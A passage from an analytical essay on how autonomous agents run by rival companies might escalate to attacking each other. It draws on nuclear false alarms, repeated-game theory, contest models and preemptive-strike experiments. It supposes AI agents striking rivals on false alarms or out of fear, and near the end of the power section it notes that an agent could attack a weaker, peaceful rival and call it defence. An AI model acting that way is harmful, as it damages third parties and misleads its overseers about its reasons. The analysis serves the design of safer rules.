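The odds that an alarm is real also depend on how common attacks are. If 1 event in 10 were an attack, as might happen during an open conflict, about 91% of alarms from the same detector would be real. In peacetime, even accurate sensors can produce many alerts when there is no attack. In 1979 and 1980, US command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile threats, according to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023). Each followed a physical signal that the sensors had detected. Staff judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening to North America, and none was an attack.

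When one agent acts on false alarms, the other agent's alarms can become more likely to be real. If Birch's agent strikes Alder after each of its 999 false alarms, Alder's agent faces about 1,000 extra attacks. If Alder's agent otherwise monitors the same mix of events as Birch's and uses the same detector, attacks now make up about 1 in 90 of those events instead of 1 in 1,000, and about half of its alarms are real instead of 9%. Alder's agent would be right to give its alarms more weight, even though neither company set out to attack the other.

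### Repeated mistakes and independent checks

The chance of a mistaken strike also accumulates over time. Suppose each of two agents faces one ambiguous but harmless event per period and independently has a 1% chance of mistakenly striking in response. The chance that neither makes a mistake in 100 periods is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one mistaken strike is about 87%. If a period is a day, 100 periods is just over three months. Even agents that both prefer peace would value it less, because they couldn't expect it to last as long.

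The obvious remedy is to let an agent strike only when two independent checks both indicate an attack. The chance of a mistake then falls from 1% to 0.01% per period, and the chance of at least one mistaken strike in 100 periods falls to about 2%. Detection also falls, from 95% to about 90%, because a real attack must now trigger both checks. In the earlier example of 100,000 events, Birch would miss about 10 attacks instead of 5, but would make only about 10 mistaken strikes instead of 999. About 90% of its strikes would then be against real attackers.

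These results hold only if the two checks make mistakes independently. The table shows how the chance of at least one mistaken strike changes if a misfire by the first check makes a misfire by the second more likely.

| Chance that the second check misfires when the first has | Chance of at least one mistaken strike in 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 2% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 100% (the second check adds nothing) | 87% |

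Checks can fail together because they use the same data. If two programs read the same faulty traffic log, both may report an attack that isn't happening. The same can happen if the checks use the same model, or models with similar training, which may make the same mistake about an unusual backup job. A second copy of the model might therefore add very little as a check. A hostile third party can also fake the evidence. Leys describes the danger of feeding an autonomous weapon false signals to make it fire first. Someone who knew what both of Birch's checks looked for could try to fool them, perhaps while making the traffic appear to come from Alder.

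The false alarms of June 1980 show how a second warning can seem to confirm the first when the same fault caused both. On 3 June, a display at the headquarters of US bomber forces showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. Twelve minutes after the first warning, a display at the Pentagon also showed 200. Podvig traces both warnings to a faulty 47-cent chip at NORAD, the command that combined readings from all the warning sensors. The chip inserted the number 2 at random into NORAD's messages to the other command centres. Staff at those centres also had direct readings from some satellites and radars, which showed no attack.

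The two companies' agents might also use the same model and mistake the same events for threats. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 periods would then fall from 87% to 63%, because their errors would coincide, but each error would make both agents strike at once.

### What errors do to tit-for-tat

How long a fight lasts after the first mistake depends on how the agents retaliate. In the best-known strategy, tit-for-tat, an agent starts peacefully and then copies what its rival did in the previous period. An agent that always used its permission after attack would behave in much the same way. Researchers usually study tit-for-tat in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier version, Alder and Birch each get 3 points if both wait and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

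If both play tit-for-tat and Birch attacks by mistake in period 1, Alder attacks in period 2. Birch waits in period 2 because Alder waited in period 1. In period 3 Birch attacks and Alder waits, and they continue taking turns until there is another error. That error is as likely to leave them both attacking in every period as to restore peace.

Over the long run, the agents spend a quarter of their time at peace, half taking turns to attack, and a quarter attacking each other simultaneously. Each averages 2 points per period instead of 3. Lowering the error rate doesn't change this average unless the rate reaches zero, because fights last longer as well as peace. This is why Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit-for-tat does drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise (random disturbances). A low error rate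 does help in a short relationship, because if each agent has a 1% chance of error per period, they can expect about 50 periods before the first mistake.

Molander's remedy is unconditional generosity, which means letting some attacks go unanswered. A mistaken strike leads to nine retaliatory strikes on average if each agent randomly ignores one attack in ten, and to two if each ignores one in three.

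Molander found that an agent can be generous without letting a rival take advantage of it. In the example, attacking a peaceful agent gains the attacker 1 point. If the agent retaliates in the next period, the attacker gets 0 instead of the 3 it would have had from peace. Attacking therefore leaves the attacker worse off on average if the agent retaliates more than a third of the time and both care about the future almost as much as the present. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that the first strike could destroy.

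Another repair is contrition, in which an agent that attacks by mistake accepts the retaliation without answering it, so the fight ends after one reply. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the two repairs using tournaments between strategies, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that hadn't adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even faster. Pavlov, a strategy that changes its choice whenever the last payoff was low, wasn't robust.

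Contrition is less suited to false alarms than this result suggests. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, as when an agent means to wait but attacks. An agent can know it has made such an error. After a false alarm, however, Birch's agent attacks intentionally because it believes that Alder attacked first. It sees nothing to be contrite about and treats Alder's reply as a second offence. Alder's agent knows it did nothing to provoke the first strike, so it has no reason to accept another.

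Contrition would work here only if Birch's agent discovered its mistake, for example by seeing the backup schedule, and was willing to accept Alder's reply without retaliating. The Forge essay argues that the number and severity of undetected errors matter more for escalation than the overall error rate. For Alder and Birch, an undetected false alarm is worse than a detected one because it rules out contrition and leaves only generosity as a repair.

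Experiments with people also favour restraint. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, but a slightly more generous partner could overcome this. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the game sometimes changed their intended moves. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they didn't retaliate after the first defection.

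A lenient agent waits for a second alarm before it responds, which makes mistaken responses less likely. If harmless events trigger independent false alarms 1% of the time, two in a row will both do so only 0.01% of the time. But if the first alarm is real, the agent has to survive that attack.

### Does machine speed remove the time to check?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when Soviet satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Petrov took no action because he thought the United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive attack, not with five missiles.

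According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar, which would have detected incoming missiles a few minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Passing the warning on would have been safer for his career. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he says that "nobody would have said a word against it." The following year, the Soviet Union apparently added a more independent check by using another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight couldn't blind both at once.

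How close the false alarm came to causing a war is uncertain. According to the BBC, Soviet protocol was to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, several levels of command stood above him, and some specialists think Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. If so, the Soviet Union was following a rule close to permission after attack, which may have done more to prevent a war than Petrov's judgement.

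The danger is greater when the people who receive the alarm already have permission to act on it. Leys describes such a case from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days and believed that the ships were trying to kill them. They had nuclear torpedoes and prior authority to use them. But the rules also required the consent of the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, whose judgement served as the second check. He didn't think the submarine was under attack and refused.

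Many people fear that machines will remove these opportunities to stop. Leys points out that soldiers may have no choice but to trust a computer when missiles arrive too fast for a person to assess them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook American or British jets for hostile targets three times. A US Defense Department review found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. An operator of such a system may approve a mistake without the time or information to correct it.

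Having time to check a warning doesn't guarantee good judgement. On 3 June 1980, NORAD reported within about three minutes that no sensor had detected an attack, but the alert lasted 33 minutes and staff twice called conferences to assess the threat. When the same fault returned three days later, bomber crews again started their engines, although people already knew that the system was producing false messages. Starting the engines was reversible, and nobody launched an attack. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little, and that the design of the system and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more.

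Software could in principle have applied some of Petrov's reasoning instantly, if its designers had programmed it to assume that a real attack would involve more than five missiles and that the new satellites were unreliable. But the radar evidence took several minutes to arrive, and faster processors wouldn't have changed this. There was also a limit to how long anyone could wait. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, American radar in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and a later system gave only three to seven minutes for missiles launched from submarines.

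Alder and Birch might be able to check much faster. Birch's agent could ask Alder's whether a backup was running, and might resolve the alarm in seconds if it could verify the answer. Designers can also program an agent to wait a minute before acting, but they would be reluctant to do so if a rival could disable it during that minute. Machine speed therefore removes the time to check mainly when striking first brings a large advantage.

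Speed makes more difference once a fight has begun. If two tit-for-tat agents exchange one strike a day, people have time to find the mistaken alarm and call each other. If they exchange one a second, 100 strikes take less than two minutes. Leys compares this danger to the 2010 "flash crash", when competing trading algorithms wiped about 10% off a major American stock index in minutes. The crash gives reason to fear rapid feedback between automated systems, but trading algorithms are supposed to react to one another continuously, whereas Birch can let its agent block traffic at machine speed and still make it wait before striking Alder.

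Blocking the traffic might also give Birch's agent time to check. If cutting the connection to Alder stops the attack, waiting a few minutes does little harm beyond the interruption. The case for an immediate strike is stronger when an attacker is already inside Birch's network and disconnecting Alder wouldn't stop the damage. But by then, Birch's agent should have better evidence than a burst of connections, and permission to act after an attack would already let it respond.

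## Does relative power settle the outcome, and does a gap in power keep the peace?

An agent three times as strong as its rival should win three fights in four, according to the simplest contest function, a formula that turns the two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning or share of the prize. In its ratio form, the formula is:

**chance of winning = own strength ÷ (own strength + rival's strength)**

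If Alder's agent has a strength of 3 and Birch's has a strength of 1, Alder wins 75% of the time. A fuller version first raises each strength to an exponent, which measures how decisive strength is. With an exponent of 2, Alder wins 90% of the time, and with an exponent of 0.5, only 63%.

At its strongest, the relative-power view is that equal rules leave the stronger side ahead both in a fight and in any bargain that avoids one. This follows easily from the formula. If a new permission lets both agents use twice as much force, their strengths become 6 and 2, and Alder still wins 75% of the time. Alder also stays ahead if the two companies make a deal. Suppose they are arguing over a pool of rented computing capacity, and a fight would cost each of them 10% of the pool's value. Alder can then expect 65% of that value from fighting, and Birch can expect 15%. Both therefore prefer any split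 that gives Alder between 65% and 85% to a fight, and every such split gives Alder most of the pool.

This depends partly on the formula. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* also cover a difference form, in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two strengths. Doubling both strengths doubles the gap, and in one version this raises Alder's chance from 73% to 88%. Under this form, an equal permission would make the stronger side more dominant. It isn't clear which form fits fights between software agents, or whether a single number can represent their skill, computing power and access to the rival's systems.

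An equal rule can also change the odds by changing who strikes first. Suppose that, in the detailed model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, surprise multiplies the attacker's strength by 1.5 and the victim's by 0.3. If Birch's agent strikes first, its strength of 1 counts as 1.5 and Alder's 3 counts as 0.9, so Birch wins 62.5% of the time instead of 25%. Relative power settles the outcome only if the permission doesn't affect who strikes first, or if the gap is too large for surprise to overcome. If Alder were 10 times as strong as Birch, Birch would win only a third of the time even with surprise.

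### Why the richer side may not be the stronger one

The formula takes strength as given, but each side chooses how much of its resources to put into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into conflict. The richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough.

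A version of the model in the lecture notes illustrates this. Suppose the pool is worth 100, and each company's chance of winning it is its share of total spending. If Birch spends 25, Alder does best by also spending 25. One more unit would raise Alder's chance by about one percentage point, which is worth about 1, the same as the unit costs. The same is true for Birch, so neither gains by changing its spending. The calculation doesn't depend on their budgets. If Alder had 300 to spend and Birch had 30, each would still win half the time, though Birch would be spending 83% of its budget and Alder 8%.

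Birch's smaller budget matters only if it is less than a quarter of the prize's value. With a budget of 9, Birch spends all of it. Alder's best response is to spend 21, which wins only 70% of the time even though Alder is now 33 times richer than Birch.

Greater skill helps Alder more reliably. If every unit it spends counts double, both companies spend about 22 and Alder wins two-thirds of the time. The lecture notes discuss a related weakness in the paradox. The model assumes that a poor country can fight as well as a rich one, so it is not very surprising that wealth makes no difference. That assumption seems reasonable for two companies that rent the same AI model, but less so if only Alder can afford the best one.

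In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) tested the model in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found some evidence for the paradox. The participants were choosing how to divide a budget, which is quite different from an AI agent deciding whether to disable another one.

If the paradox holds, equal permission can change the existing order. Suppose Alder held most of the pool under an enforced ban on force. Once both sides may fight for it, Alder could face an even contest with a much poorer rival. The contest is also wasteful, since the two companies spend 50 between them to decide who gets 100. Both would prefer to split the pool evenly and spend nothing, but that arrangement isn't stable, because if Birch spent nothing, Alder could take the whole pool with very little effort.

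### Power compared with what each side already has

A strong agent that already has most of the pool has little reason to fight for the rest. This is the central point of *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996), which models two states bargaining over territory. Each state can accept an offer, make a counteroffer or attack. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it would get more from fighting, after subtracting the cost, than from the existing division. At most one state can be dissatisfied, because fighting is costly and both agree on who would probably win.

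If each side also knows the other's cost of fighting, there is never a war. The satisfied side offers just enough that the other prefers accepting to fighting. War becomes possible when the satisfied side doesn't know how much is enough. A larger offer is safer but may give away more than necessary, so the satisfied side often accepts some risk of war.

Suppose Alder would win 75% of fights, and its cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20% of the pool's value. Alder knows its exact cost, but Birch knows only the range. Birch's own cost is 10%. If the pool is currently split evenly, Birch could rule out an attack by offering Alder 75%. But Birch does better on average by offering 70%, even though there is a one in four chance that Alder's cost is below 5%, in which case Alder rejects the offer and attacks. The table keeps Alder's strength the same and changes only its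 current share of the pool.

| Alder's share of the pool | What Birch does | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | Concedes nothing | 0% |
| 72% | Concedes nothing | 15% |
| 50% | Offers 70% | 25% |

In Powell's model, the danger comes from a mismatch between each side's power and its share of the pool, so equal strength would not remove it. If each side would win half of all fights but Birch had only 25% of the pool, Birch would be the dissatisfied one. With the same uncertainty and the same losses from fighting, there would again be a 25% chance of a fight.

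Powell therefore disagrees with two older schools of thought. One holds that an even balance of power is safest because it restrains both sides. The other holds that a large imbalance is safest because the weak side gives in and the strong side doesn't need to fight. Powell thinks each school has noticed one of two opposing effects. As a state gets weaker, it becomes more likely to accept any particular demand, but its rival also demands more.

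Historical studies haven't settled whether an even balance of power is more peaceful than an uneven one. Powell cites one that found even balances more peaceful, two that found the opposite, and another that found them more peaceful in the nineteenth century but less peaceful in the twentieth. Others found no clear relationship, or that war was least likely at both extremes. If Powell is right, studies that measure power but not what each side already has could easily produce mixed results.

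Other formal models disagree too. Powell notes one in which the balance of power does not affect the chance of war, and another in which war is least likely when power is uneven and dissatisfaction makes no difference. More recently, *A Theory of Power Wars* by Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) came closer to Powell's view. They distinguish military power from political power, which determines what a side can get without fighting, and find that a mismatch between the two is a key cause of war.

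Powell's argument only partially supports the relative-power view. Suppose an enforced rule had split the pool evenly, and both agents then received permission to attack. Alder could credibly threaten to fight, so Birch would offer it 70% of the pool. The stronger side would come out ahead, as the relative-power view predicts, but because of the permission. The permission would also create a 25% chance of a fight that the old rule had prevented.

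The model leaves out much of what makes software agents dangerous to each other. It assumes that neither side gains by striking first, that power stays fixed, and that both sides know how much power each has. Bargaining also requires something the two sides can divide. Two agents could split time on a graphics processor fairly easily, but Birch can't safely hand over 70% of its customers' private data to avoid an attack.

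### When a large gap makes peace easier

Chassang and Padró i Miquel do include a first-strike advantage, and they ask whether unequal rivals find it easier to keep the peace. For equal rivals, the earlier condition compared the value of lasting peace, V, with the payoffs from striking first (F), fighting simultaneously (W) and being surprised (S). When one side is stronger, each has its own F, W and S. Peace survives strategic risk if:

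**(V − F) for the stronger × (V − F) for the weaker > (W − S) for the stronger × (W − S) for the weaker**

V − F, which is what a side loses by attacking a peaceful rival, must also be positive for each side. W − S is a side's pre-emptive motive. The two sides' pre-emptive motives are multiplied because if Birch has a strong reason to strike early, Alder has more reason to worry about being struck, and its own motive to strike early matters more.

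Suppose V is 11, the winner gets a prize of 12, and any fight does each side 2 points of damage. As before, striking first multiplies a side's strength by 1.5 and being struck first multiplies it by 0.3. In an equal fight, each side wins half the time, so W is 6 − 2 = 4. An agent that strikes first has a strength of 1.5 against 0.3 and wins five times out of six, so F is 10 − 2 = 8. Its victim wins one time in six, so S is 2 − 2 = 0. The table shows the same calculation for unequal rivals.

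| Strength | V − F, stronger | V − F, weaker | Product | W − S, stronger | W − S, weaker | Product | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 16 | No |
| 3 to 1 | 1.75 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 10.1 | No |
| 10 to 1 | 1.24 | 9 | 11.1 | 2.9 | 0.86 | 2.5 | Yes |

Only the most unequal pair, at 10 to 1, can keep the peace. Birch's agent is so likely to lose that it would gain very little by attacking early. Alder's agent knows this, and would probably survive a surprise attack anyway.

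A moderate advantage doesn't help as much. At 3 to 1, the stronger side's pre-emptive motive is 4.5, up from 4 between equals, because a surprise attack would make it lose a fight it would otherwise expect to win. In this example, peace becomes possible only at about 3.2 to 1.

Inequality always makes attacking a peaceful rival more tempting for the stronger side. In the table, Alder's loss from attacking falls from 3 points to 1.24. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that if the payoffs were common knowledge, so that neither side feared a surprise, inequality would only make peace harder. Under strategic risk, inequality can help keep the peace because it reduces fear by more than it increases temptation.

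This holds only if the weaker side can still do enough damage to make an attack unprofitable. If Alder became overwhelmingly strong, it would almost certainly win the prize of 12 but lose 2 points to damage, leaving 10. That is less than the 11 points it gets from peace, so it would have no reason to attack. But if a fight did only half a point of damage, Alder would get 11.5 from attacking and peace would fail. In the general model, the relevant damage is what the weaker side can still do after a surprise attack. The result therefore supports restrained superiority but not a monopoly on force.

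A small company's agent might not meet this condition. Birch could also help meet it by patching its systems well enough to make an attack slow and expensive for Alder. But if Alder's agent can disable Birch's in a few seconds at no risk to itself, Birch depends on something else to restrain Alder, such as the law or Alder's concern for its reputation.

The example also suggests that a rule matters most between rivals of similar strength. Suppose an enforced rule takes 2 points from anyone who attacks a peaceful rival. Between equals, the left-hand product rises from 9 to 25, which is above 16, so peace becomes possible. At 10 to 1, peace was already possible without the penalty. Permission to attack on suspicion therefore does the most harm between similar rivals if it excuses most attackers from the penalty. It can also expose a very weak side to attack if only the penalty kept a stronger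 rival from profiting.

### Rising powers, first moves and the cost of a fight

Baliga and Sjöström study what happens as a gap in power closes. In their game of rival claims to territory, a rising power starts out weaker than an established one and holds less territory. If only one side makes a demand, it asks for exactly as much as the other would give up to avoid fighting, so they fight only when both make demands at the same time.

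As the rising power gets stronger, it becomes more willing to make demands and the established power becomes less willing. Which change matters more depends on their starting positions. If their shares of territory originally matched their strengths, so that both were equally likely to make demands, a small increase in the rising power's strength makes conflict more likely. Territory is worth more to a side that has little of it, so the rising power's willingness to make demands grows faster than the established power's shrinks. Once the rising power is strong enough, further increases make conflict less likely, because the established power usually gives way.

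In an invented example, each side starts by making demands 30% of the time. They fight when both make demands, so the chance of a fight is 9%. If the rising side's rate increases to 45% and the established side's falls to 25%, the chance is about 11%. If the rates then move to 80% and 8%, it drops to about 6%. The established side ends up worse off despite fewer fights because it keeps giving up territory.

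An example shows why making fights moderately more damaging can encourage demands, as found earlier. Suppose two equal sides would each win half of all simultaneous fights, and moving first raises the chance of winning to 60%. A side that refuses a demand therefore wins 40% of the time. If its losses from fighting equal 10% of the value of the whole territory, refusing is worth 30% of that value, so it will accept any share of at least 30%. If its losses equal 20%, it will accept a 20% share. If they equal 40% or more, it will give up the whole territory.

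Beyond that point, challengers have nothing more to demand, and further increases in the cost reduce conflict. When the sides are equal, the turning point comes when the cost and the first-mover advantage (here 10 percentage points) add up to half. A larger first-mover advantage also leads to bigger demands and more conflict.

This is a problem for the deterrence view. Permission to retaliate makes a fight more damaging, and moderate retaliation could encourage Alder to demand more because it expects Birch to back down. However, this argument only applies if Birch has a chance to concede. If Alder's agent attacks without making a demand, the fear of a surprise attack that Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe is more relevant.

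Baliga and Sjöström found that concern for the future can restrain both sides, because a side that loses territory now becomes more aggressive later, when it has less to lose and more to win back. In one example, two equal sides that care only about the present each make demands 20% of the time, which gives a 4% chance of conflict. If there is a second round and they care about it as much as the first, neither makes a demand in the first round. A very strong side with a very small share of the territory might still make one. An AI agent trained only to win the current dispute would lack this restraint, even if its company planned to stay in business for a long time.

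### Arming when one side builds faster

So far, the agents' strength has been fixed or has changed for reasons outside their control. In the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) models two states that can build up their strength. In each period, each state chooses whether to add a unit of arms, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack.

In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least a certain multiple of the defender's arms. If the multiple is 1.5 and two states have two units each, a state that secretly built one more would have a ratio of 3 to 2 and could win. At three units each, one more gives only 4 to 3, which isn't enough, so equal states build three units each and stop. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, equal states stop after one unit each. The smaller the required advantage, the longer the arms race lasts,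 and if any advantage is enough, it never ends.

Equal states may go to war because they expect an arms race to be expensive, not because of the race itself. They may prefer to fight at once rather than pay to reach the point where peace is stable. This is more likely if attack has the advantage, because they would then have to build more before they could stop.

Fearon's analysis of unequal builders is preliminary. It uses the ratio contest function, so if one state builds twice as fast and both keep building, its odds of winning stay at 2 to 1. If those odds make war more attractive than peace, the faster state has no reason to wait and attacks in the first period. For war to be more attractive, the odds must be better than 2 to 1 if the winner gains only half the value of the loser's resources, but anything better than even odds is enough if it gains the full value.

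When the faster state's advantage is smaller, both states build at first and the danger comes later. If the slower state is certain to keep up, the faster one can save money by not building. But then the slower one doesn't need to build either, which gives the faster one a chance to build and attack. Both states therefore have to be unpredictable, and sometimes the slower one doesn't build when the faster one does, which leaves it open to attack.

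Unequal aims cause similar uncertainty. Fearon also considers a state that wants only security and another that wants territory. In the five numerical cases he calculated, the chance of war was between about 0.2% and 1.5%. The state that wants security usually builds more weapons, because it has to deter the other, which has no use for weapons it can't gain from. A build-up is therefore weak evidence that an agent is aggressive, and allowing agents to strike a rival because it is arming could punish the more peaceful side.

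### How quickly a gap can close

Fearon's results depend on how much a state can build before its rival notices. A company could build a lot unnoticed, because it can develop a better agent privately and install it overnight. Powell's assumption that both sides know who would win is doubtful for the same reason. Alder may know how strong Birch's agent was last month but not how strong it is today.

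A peace that depends on a gap in power could therefore be brief. In the worked example, peace was possible when Alder's agent was 10 times as strong as Birch's, but not when the ratio fell below about 3.2 to 1. If Birch's agent doubled in strength every four months and Alder's didn't improve, the ratio would fall below that level in just under seven months. Peace would become possible again only when Birch's agent was about 3.2 times as strong as Alder's. The dangerous period in between would last a little over a year.

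Equal rates of progress don't guarantee a stable gap either, if improvements arrive in large steps. Suppose both companies replace their agents once a year with ones four times as strong. If Birch replaces its agents first, Alder's 10 to 1 advantage falls to 2.5 to 1 until Alder replaces its own.

If the stronger agent expects the gap in power to close, it may attack before that happens. The value of 11 for peace assumed that peace would last. Suppose peace is worth 1.1 points per period and Alder values each period at 90% of the one before. If Alder expects an equal fight, worth 4 points, once Birch catches up, peace is worth less than 11 to it now. Striking first at 10 to 1 brings Alder about 9.8 points, so it does better to attack immediately if it expects the equal fight within 16 periods (just under four months if a period is a week), and to wait if it expects the fight later.

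In that case, Alder would be striking out of fear of what Birch will be able to do later, and Birch may not be planning an attack. A rule that allows strikes only against an imminent attack would not permit this strike. But if nobody checks what Alder's agent believed, the agent could strike a weaker, peaceful rival and call it defence.

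## What happens when people are given equal or wider rights to strike first?

Formal models can identify when fear gives someone a reason to attack, but not how often real people act on it. Psychologists and economists have tested this by giving pairs of strangers some money and a way to destroy most of each other's share.

### A button that disables the other player

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which two people sit at separate computers, each with a red button on the screen. Each starts with 1,500 yen and has 60 seconds to decide whether to press. If neither does, both keep all their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press.

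A player who attacks a peaceful partner ends up with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500, so the predatory motive is −100 yen. If the partner is going to attack, a player who waits ends up with 500 yen, while one who tries to attack first gets an average of 950 yen if both are equally fast, so the pre-emptive motive is 450 yen.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up study of the same game, found that almost half of the players pressed the button when both could. In another version, only one of the two players could press the button and hurt the other, so that player had nothing to fear from their partner. One person out of 26 pressed it.

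This is the closest laboratory test of equal permission, and it supports the view that equal permission escalates conflict. If half of all players attack and they choose independently, at least one player attacks in 75% of pairs, compared with about 4% of pairs when only one player can. The game leaves little room for deterrence, because the victim of a first strike can't retaliate. Players can also attack on suspicion without being penalized, and nobody checks whether the suspicion was reasonable.

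However, players without a working button had neither permission nor the ability to attack. Under a no-force rule, Alder's and Birch's agents would still be able to attack. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a threat disappears, and a rule would achieve that only if each side trusted the other to obey it.

### Were the attackers wrong to be afraid?

About half of the players attacked, so it was reasonable to expect an attack, although Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes the players as having no reasonable expectation that the other would want to attack. Neither player could gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But against a partner with a 50% chance of attacking, waiting brings an average of 1,000 yen and attacking brings 1,175. A player who correctly guessed how others would behave, and cared only about money, should have attacked.

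With these payoffs, attacking is the better choice when the partner's chance of attacking is above about 18%. This break-even point changes in studies that used different amounts of money. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) gave each player 500 yen. Attacking first cost 100 yen, and being attacked cost 400. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) reports that Nir Halevy of Stanford University paid both players $3 if neither attacked. If anyone attacked, the first to do so got $2.50 and the other got $0.50.

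The table compares how many people attacked with the break-even points, which assume that both players are equally fast and care only about their average earnings.

| Experiment | Both wait | Attack first | Be attacked | Attacking pays if the partner's chance of attacking is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | ¥1,500 | ¥1,400 | ¥500 | 18% | Almost 50% |
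| Halevy, reported by Chipman | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one person against one | ¥500 | ¥400 | ¥100 | 40% | About 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | ¥1,000 | ¥900 | ¥500 | 33% | 19% |

In the last experiment, waiting was the better choice because most other people waited. Its 176 participants had less to lose from a surprise attack than the original players. The predatory motive was still −100 yen, but the pre-emptive motive was 200 yen instead of 450. The theory would predict fewer attacks under these conditions, and the researchers had suggested that the smaller loss might weaken fear.

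The payoffs can't be the whole explanation, because Halevy's game had the same break-even point of 33%, yet 50% of his players attacked. A group's expectations of peace or attack may be self-fulfilling. The experiments also took place in different countries, and small differences in wording may matter. The instructions in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* avoided words such as "attack" and "defense".

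People were more peaceful than the model of strategic risk suggests. All four games fail Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test for when peace can hold, since every break-even point is below 50%, but at least half of the players in each game waited.

More time to think didn't seem to reduce attacks much. In the original game, players had a minute to act, but almost everyone who attacked did so within the first second. Mifune and colleagues gave their players five minutes to decide before the game began, and about 40% still attacked in one-on-one games. The players learned nothing about their partner in that time. A delay would be more useful to Birch's agent if it could use the time to check whether Alder was running a backup.

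### Fear, spite and a button that only protects

Players in this game could attack out of spite, since a successful attacker ends up far ahead of the victim. The one-sided version was meant to separate spite from fear. One attack out of 26 suggests very little spite, but a later study found more.

In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, Liu, Song and Li (2022) repeated the comparison with Chinese university students and analyzed data from 140 of them. Each student started with 150 coins, lost 10 for attacking and lost 100 if attacked. When both players had a button, 56.5% attacked, compared with 32.4% when only one player had a button, even though the other player could not attack.

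Equal permission therefore increased attacks because there was a second possible attacker and because each player was readier to attack. If two players each attacked at the one-sided rate of 32.4%, there would be a strike in about 54% of pairs. At the actual rate of 56.5%, there would be one in about 81%. Each reason accounts for roughly half of the increase from 32% to 81%. In the 2013 experiment, nearly all of the increase came from readiness to attack.

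It isn't clear why so many people attacked a harmless partner. The instructions described pressing the red button as preventing the other player from causing a loss. If players who had the only button read the same description, some may have pressed it because it sounded like the safe choice. Spite or confusion could also explain some of the attacks, although the researchers excluded 11 people who hadn't read or understood the rules.

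Liu and colleagues then let everyone play again with an added blue button. Pressing it cost both players 10 coins and prevented any further attack, so players could protect themselves without doing the other person much harm.

| | Attack (red) | Protect (blue) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players armed, red button only | 57% | – | 43% |
| Both players armed, blue button added | 13% | 46% | 41% |
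| One player armed, red button only | 32% | – | 68% |
| One player armed, blue button added | 17% | 11% | 72% |

When both players were armed, about the same share of people acted as before, but most of them now protected themselves instead of attacking. Adding the blue button also lowered the attack rate to roughly the same level whether or not the partner was armed. This suggests that most of the extra attacks under equal permission were attempts to stay safe, and that people attacked because the game offered no gentler way to protect themselves.

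Birch can usually defend itself by gentler means, such as blocking Alder's traffic. An agent that behaved like these students would often choose such measures over a strike when they worked equally well. But blocking traffic is less reliable than the blue button, which was a perfect defence.

A similar result holds for conflict between groups. *What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2016) varied how far people saw their group as the attacker or the defender in a conflict. To protect their own group, people retaliated and also attacked first when the other group was a potential threat. Removing that threat substantially reduced aggression and led to full peace between the groups.

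The emotion behind a pre-emptive attack is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues asked players to rate, from 0 to 10, how worried they were that the other person would press the button. The average was 4.9 when both players had a button and 1.9 when only the player giving the rating had one. The lower score is unsurprising, since the other person could not attack. More worried players were more likely to attack, but they rated their worry after choosing, so some attackers may have reported more fear to justify their choice.

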